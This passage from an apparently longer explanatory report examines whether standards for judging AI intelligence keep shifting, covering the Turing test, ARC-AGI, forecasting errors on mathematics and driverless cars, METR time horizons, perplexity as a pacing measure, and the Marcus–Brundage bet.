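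### If nobody moved, did the goalposts?

Critics often reply that the demands came from different people at different times. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives two explanations for the changing tests. Either "we" keep redefining intelligence to exclude machines, or we now better understand what intelligence is. But neither explanation applies if "we" are different people who disagreed all along.

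Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* has the same problem. In it, Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's suggestion that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. That may well be true, but it is a guess about first impressions, which are weak evidence because ELIZA also made a good one.

Critics can seem to raise the bar even if none of them changes their standard. Suppose ten critics each set a different fixed standard in 1990. As machines improve, nine of them are satisfied one after another and say so, until only the critic who set the hardest test still objects. A newspaper reader who hears only from the latest objector will think that critics have raised the bar nine times.

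This reply works for individual critics, and the record on chess mostly supports it, with Hofstadter the exception. It defends the critics' shared conclusion less well. If new people can always join with new demands, no result could refute the group's claim that machines aren't intelligent. We can avoid this problem by holding each person to their own earlier statement and counting the critics who are satisfied as well as those who aren't. A critic who stays silent after a machine meets her stated test deserves some suspicion.

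People who argue that machines are intelligent can also set a standard after seeing what machines can do. According to Johnson, who described the *Nature* comment for the University of California, Chen and colleagues replace a single test with three tiers of evidence. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, the next is olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues judge that the best language models have reached the first two. The tiers may be a reasonable way to assess intelligence, but they were published when models had already reached two of the three.

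### Are the words to blame?

Some critics think arguments about goalposts are hopeless because the words "AI" and "AGI" don't refer to anything definite. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial interests of the companies trying to build it, or the beliefs of its enthusiasts. In their view, talk of AGI also helps technology leaders avoid accountability and attract public money. They advise anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up.

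In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, also objects to the older term, calling it a marketing label that researchers invented to win funding for a 1956 summer project. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate or recognise faces, which Bender describes as separate systems built for particular purposes. That description fits Deep Blue well but recent chatbots less well. GPT-6 Astra did well at both research-level mathematics and unfamiliar video games, and people use the same kind of model to translate and write code.

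People with different aims make similar complaints. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) warns of an "illusion of consensus", in which researchers seem to share a goal because they share a word. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, call companies' definitions "political instruments" and point out that a contract with an AGI clause may reward a company for delay or for keeping the term vague.

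*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies the criticism to individual tests. It argues that many benchmarks lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. To test "mathematical ability", for instance, researchers should first define it and decide why they want to measure it, then write questions to fit, and then check that the scores reflect it. The paper cites a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of the ability or none at all, and slightly less than half came with no evidence or argument that they measured it.

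If nobody defined the ability beforehand, nobody can tell whether a new test measures it better than the old one. A company therefore can't claim that its machine demonstrated "reasoning" by passing such a test, nor can a critic claim to know what "real reasoning" would have required.

Companies can also weaken a good test by preparing for it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, admitted that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that its Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create the FrontierMath benchmark, and neither disclosed this until OpenAI announced a high score. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions. Neither case proves that the models lacked ability. But if developers tailor models to a benchmark, b can rise from year to year while the questions stay the same. Replacing a test for that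 reason doesn't move the goalposts, as long as somebody can show the tailoring happened.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in June 2026 that a vague term can still be useful, because it can give a clear direction when the goal is distant and become unclear only as the goal gets closer. "Drive to London" is a good instruction in Edinburgh, but a driver who has reached the suburbs needs a street name. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Summits and Goalposts*, makes a similar point about AGI. In about 2006, the term usefully distinguished a general system from programs that filtered spam or detected credit card fraud. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall far short of others', so the term no longer gives a clear direction.

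The differences between definitions of AGI didn't matter when systems such as spam filters failed all of them. Making the term more precise as machines improve is not necessarily cheating, since it can clarify what people meant without changing it. But the vagueness also lets people pick whichever definition suits them. Hanna and Bender's complaint is strongest here, because the companies that announce AGI profit from doing so. When judging a particular system, it is safest to drop the term and state which ability is being tested, which people the system is being compared with and what score it needs.

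### Four questions to ask

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a changed test.

Whether a critic can fairly change a test depends partly on whether she offered the old one as sufficient. If she said only that an intelligent machine would have to play chess, a machine that plays chess has met one requirement, and she can consistently ask for more. But if she said that playing chess would prove intelligence, she needs to explain why she is now asking for more.

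**Is there independent evidence of a flaw?** This is the most important question, because without such evidence there is no reason to raise b.

**Would people pass the new test?** If most people would fail it, a machine's failure can't show that the machine is less intelligent than they are. Such a test may still be reasonable if the machine has to do a demanding job.

A critic who changes a test should state the new task, passing score and conditions before the next machine tries it. Otherwise the critic can change the new test too once a machine passes it.

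| | Chess | Turing test | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test offered as sufficient? | By Hofstadter, but not by Dreyfus | By Turing, on Block's reading | Not by its designers |
| Independent evidence of a flaw? | Strong | Moderate | Some, but of unknown size |
| Would people pass the new test? | Yes, if it is ordinary conversation | Depends on the version | Less easily with each version |
| New bar fixed in advance? | No agreed replacement | In the 2002 bet | For each version, but not for the series |

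Chess is the clearest case of a justified change, because IBM's engineers knew how Deep Blue chose its moves and anyone could see that it did nothing but play chess. Its win remains a real achievement at chess. But the critics didn't agree on what should replace chess as a test, which weakened their case and left room for further argument.

The Turing test is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about what Turing meant it to do. Block points to a passage where Turing accepts that a thinking machine might fail the test, but says this need not trouble us if a machine can do well on it. Block takes this to mean that passing is enough to show that a machine thinks. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) reports that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, treated the test as a "strong criterion" but never thought of running it. Chollet thinks Turing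 meant the test mainly as a device in a philosophical argument.

GPT-4.5's success in the short version of the Turing test depended heavily on its persona, which is independent evidence against that version. This is a good reason to distrust five minutes of small talk, but not to dismiss all conversation as evidence. Kurzweil and Kapor's two-hour version is a fair replacement because they set its rules in 2002 and it compares the machine with real people. The Personal Imitation Game may be useful for other purposes, but it is a poor test of human-level intelligence. The researcher's own friends imitated him no better than the system did, so a machine could fail the test and still match a person.

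The ARC Prize Foundation has a good defence against the charge of moving the goalposts, because it never treated a high score as proof of AGI. It also had evidence that at least one model had been trained on ARC material, but no evidence of how much this had helped. Chollet and colleagues defend revising the test regularly as part of the method, since they regard adapting to new tasks as the essence of intelligence.

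People have done less well on each new version of ARC-AGI, which has weakened the comparison between models and humans. This didn't matter when models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, but it would if a future model failed a new version about as often as ordinary people did.

A bigger problem for the series is Chollet's rule that AGI arrives only when no tasks are left that are easy for people but hard for AI. People would fail the reverse of this rule, because it is simple to create tasks that are easy for computers but hard for people, such as Chollet's own example of multiplying ten-digit numbers. He would answer that the goal is to match the range of human abilities, so only human strengths count. That definition of AGI is consistent, but under it a machine could outperform people at almost everything and still not qualify because it gets one easy task wrong, such as counting the keys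 on a ring.

The rule also has no deadline for finding a suitable task. If designers fail to find one, the machine may have become general, or they may have run out of ideas. The foundation could make the rule testable by announcing, before it launches ARC-AGI-4 in 2027, how many designers will search, how long they will have, and what share of ordinary people must solve a task for it to count as easy.

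## Do shifting standards distort forecasts and judgements of AI progress?

Dated, precisely worded forecasts of AI progress have included large errors in both directions. Machines became good at mathematics years before most forecasters expected, and driverless cars arrived years late. Most of these forecasts failed on their original wording, so shifting standards can't explain the errors. Shifting standards cause more trouble when a forecast is vague enough for people to dispute whether it came true, and when researchers run out of tests hard enough to measure progress.

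### Mathematics came early

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI would reach on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had forecast.

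In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, while experts put it at 8.6%. The typical superforecaster expected it in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

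Events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43, so the olympiad result alone doesn't prove the superforecasters were wrong. But the MATH forecasters had erred by a lot in the same direction.

Other forecasters expected too much progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% that summer on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. According to a comment in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the best score rose from about 64% when the scenario came out to about 75% shortly before the deadline, roughly half the expected gain.

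### Driverless cars came late

In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would "next year for sure" have more than a million robotaxis on the road. It had none in 2020. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. Musk promised 500 cars there by the end of that year, then reduced the target to about 60. Paying passengers do now ride in cars with nobody at the wheel, as he forecast, though mostly in Waymo's.

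Musk was one of many executives whose predictions about driverless cars failed. Brooks, the robotics researcher, keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives made in 2017 or earlier. Eighteen were due to come true by the end of 2025, but none had.

By 2021, people commonly said that full automation was getting further away. Uber had sold its driverless division in December 2020, and Lyft sold its own a few months later. That pessimism still looks right for private cars that can drive anywhere, but it was wrong for taxis. Waymo had already opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, and it later expanded to other cities.

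Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. In many of them, he said that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast is easier to get right because it is also correct if the event never happens, but people called him a pessimist at the time. For example, he predicted that electric cars wouldn't make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, too low for any choice of definition to make the forecast wrong.

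His forecasts about taxis are harder to score. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he put it in a new category, "hemming and hawing", because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do. He argues that companies promised cars that needed no such help and haven't delivered them.

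SAE's 2021 standard weakens that defence because it distinguishes remote advice from remote driving, and a car that only receives advice can still count as driverless. Brooks has a better argument in the original wording, which specified arbitrary stops. Waymo's stops aren't quite arbitrary, because it chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

He applied a different rule to another forecast. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared that he had been right that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He had originally meant cars without remote helpers but now also counted Waymo's, which have them. To his credit, this made the forecast easier to disprove, and it still looks likely to hold, since Waymo was in 13 metropolitan areas by September. If he also counted Waymo's cars for the 2032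 forecast, though, only the argument about drop-off points would keep that forecast from being wrong.

Brooks was more generous to himself about chatbots. He had predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that forecast. He got the date right, but the models fit only a loose reading of "beyond", since he also explains that they are built on deep learning.

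### Was the bar wrong, or the speed?

| Forecast | Expected | Result | Could a different bar explain the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% or 8.6% chance | Gold in July 2025 | No |
| Best SWE-bench score, summer 2025 | 85% | About 75% | No |
| Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Over a million | None | No |
| Taxis with arbitrary stops in a major city | Not before 2032 | Close match by the end of 2024 | Yes |

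The first four errors were misjudgements of speed. Brooks plausibly suggests that forecasts for driverless cars were too early because people confuse the speed of new ideas with the much slower speed of large-scale deployment. A high score on MATH needs only one good model, whereas a million driverless taxis need factories, permits and a way to handle rare events on the road.

Surveys of AI researchers are more ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a large survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report attributes the 69-year gap to the second question requiring economic deployment as well as ability, but it also notes that rephrasing the same definition can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

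The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from a survey one year before. Respondents may have learned that progress was faster than they had thought. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, which may have changed what they pictured as "every task". The medians alone can't separate these explanations.

People who dismiss each AI success as a trick might also expect too little of the next model, so moving goalposts could in principle cause underestimates. To test this, researchers would have to ask forecasters how much each success impressed them, then check whether the unimpressed ones made lower and less accurate forecasts of the next model's performance. The MATH and olympiad forecasts don't include forecasters' reactions to earlier successes.

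### A measure in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in human working time, a unit that can stay the same when the tests change. It works out a model's "time horizon" in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. It estimates the time for some of the longest tasks.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
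3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

With t for the time a person needs, h for the horizon and b for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

A horizon of 27 hours therefore describes tasks that take a person 27 hours, however long the model takes. A 50% success rate is also an undemanding standard. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but its horizon for 80% reliability was only 25 minutes. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.8, which would put its horizon for 99% reliability at roughly half a minute. This last figure is an extrapolation, and METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring 99% reliability accurately would take many more tasks, most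 of them very short.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), which is about tenfold growth a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Earlier growth was slower. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025.

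This trend alone doesn't show that AI will soon replace much office work, though people use it to argue that, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. METR's tasks are less messy than real jobs, and its own research found that models do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model could therefore advance quickly through the short tasks on the chart while improving less than it appears to.

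The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were unusually fast or slow for their profession, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time as well.

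### When the tasks run out

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. That month Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longer tasks at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because so few tasks were still too hard for it. For the November update, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

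Changing the tasks makes even a careful forecast hard to score. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called this forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

The November figure of 27 hours makes the January forecast look very good and the March one much too high. But Cotra's March guess was about "the sorts of software tasks" METR was using then, and METR had measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If these are more difficult for a model than old tasks of the same length would be, the figure for the old kind of task could be higher. Cotra had doubted that METR would be able to measure that figure. She also wondered whether very long horizons mean anything, since a project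 that takes a person a year is often a collection of shorter tasks.

METR could reduce this doubt by testing the same models on overlapping sets of old and new tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to combine many benchmarks on one scale. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and 2% on a new one, while model B scores 95% and 40%. Researchers can use these scores to estimate how much harder the new test is, then compare A with a later model that took only the new one. The scale still works when a single benchmark saturates, but it covers only the abilities that someone chose to test.

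### Perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different kind of yardstick in late 2026. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. To measure this they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next, then:

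perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A lower perplexity is better. A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/2 once and 1/8 once has a perplexity of 4, as if it had chosen at random among four words each time.

This measure helps avoid moving goalposts. New text appears every day, so researchers don't have to invent harder questions, and no one has to judge whether an answer shows intelligence. The measure can also show changes in the pace of progress. METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

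Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it any better at predicting text.

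Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only basis for a limit. Companies normally want good scores, but a limit would give them a reason to look worse than they are. Perplexity also has no useful human baseline. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next word than even small language models, which nobody considered superhuman in general. A company would need some other test to show how far beyond people a model with a given perplexity score is. Perplexity is more convincing as a record of one company's progress on a fixed, secret set of text.

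### Work that is hard to mark

METR's 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and progress elsewhere may be slower. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that the measures showing acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train on the results.

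The November METR update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the gap between performance on verifiable and hard-to-score tasks can grow while both improve.

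Jobs have always involved deciding what to do, and most have no set of correct answers to check against. Asking AI to do open-ended work therefore doesn't move the goalposts, even though this demand has become prominent just as models have mastered checkable tasks. AI's results still need to be compared with people's. Leading AI conferences reject most papers written by people, so the rejection of an AI-written paper is informative only alongside the rejection rate for human papers of the same kind, ideally from reviewers who don't know which is which.

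Despite the gap, Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect rapid progress, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine most of its effects. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and give resistance to driverless cars as an example.

### Putting money on it

A public bet requires two people who disagree to agree on a test. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published the terms of one in late 2024, and it is still open. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of the ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

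Marcus published an earlier list in 2022, when he offered Musk a bet that Musk never accepted. It had five tasks, including the kitchen test, and AI had to pass three by 2029. The 2024 list keeps four of the five, including understanding a film and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. It drops the kitchen test, adds writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making Nobel-level discoveries, and raises the pass mark from 60% to 80%.

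The second list sets a higher bar in some ways, but Marcus didn't raise it to discount a success, because no machine had passed three of the original tasks. Brundage also accepted the new bar. The two lists will be useful evidence if AI passes the first list but not the second, since Marcus could then say which result he considers more important and why.

The wording could still make the bet hard to settle. GPT-6 Astra has turned one difficult proof into a checkable form, but the bet requires doing this for arbitrary proofs. Judges will also have to decide whether a book is good enough for a Pulitzer, which human juries disagree about every year.

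### The cost of each mistake

Discounting real advances does the most harm where preparation takes a long time. Britain's detailed rules for driverless cars, for example, are due about three years after the Act that calls for them. A government that waited until everyone agreed driverless cars worked would start that process years late. The same applies to retraining workers or testing medical AI in hospitals. Some forecasters at leading AI companies expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026. The RAND report on AGI forecasting warns that if they are right, institutions will have to prepare far faster than they normally do.

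Declaring success too early leads people to rely on systems that aren't ready. In a METR trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. A manager who relied on their impressions would have bought more tools that were slowing the team down. Brooks's complaint about the word "driverless" also matters in practice, because city officials who take the word literally may not ask how many remote staff a company has on duty. That number mattered when the lights failed in San Francisco.

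The RAND report suggests that governments choose observable triggers for revising their plans instead of arguing about dates. One trigger is AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and another is AI automating more than half of AI research. Even the first is open to interpretation. By March 2026, according to Cotra, agents had built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), projects that would have taken a person weeks or months. But these jobs were unusually well specified, and the results weren't perfect. A government using this trigger would have to decide beforehand how detailed the instructions can be and how many faults to allow.
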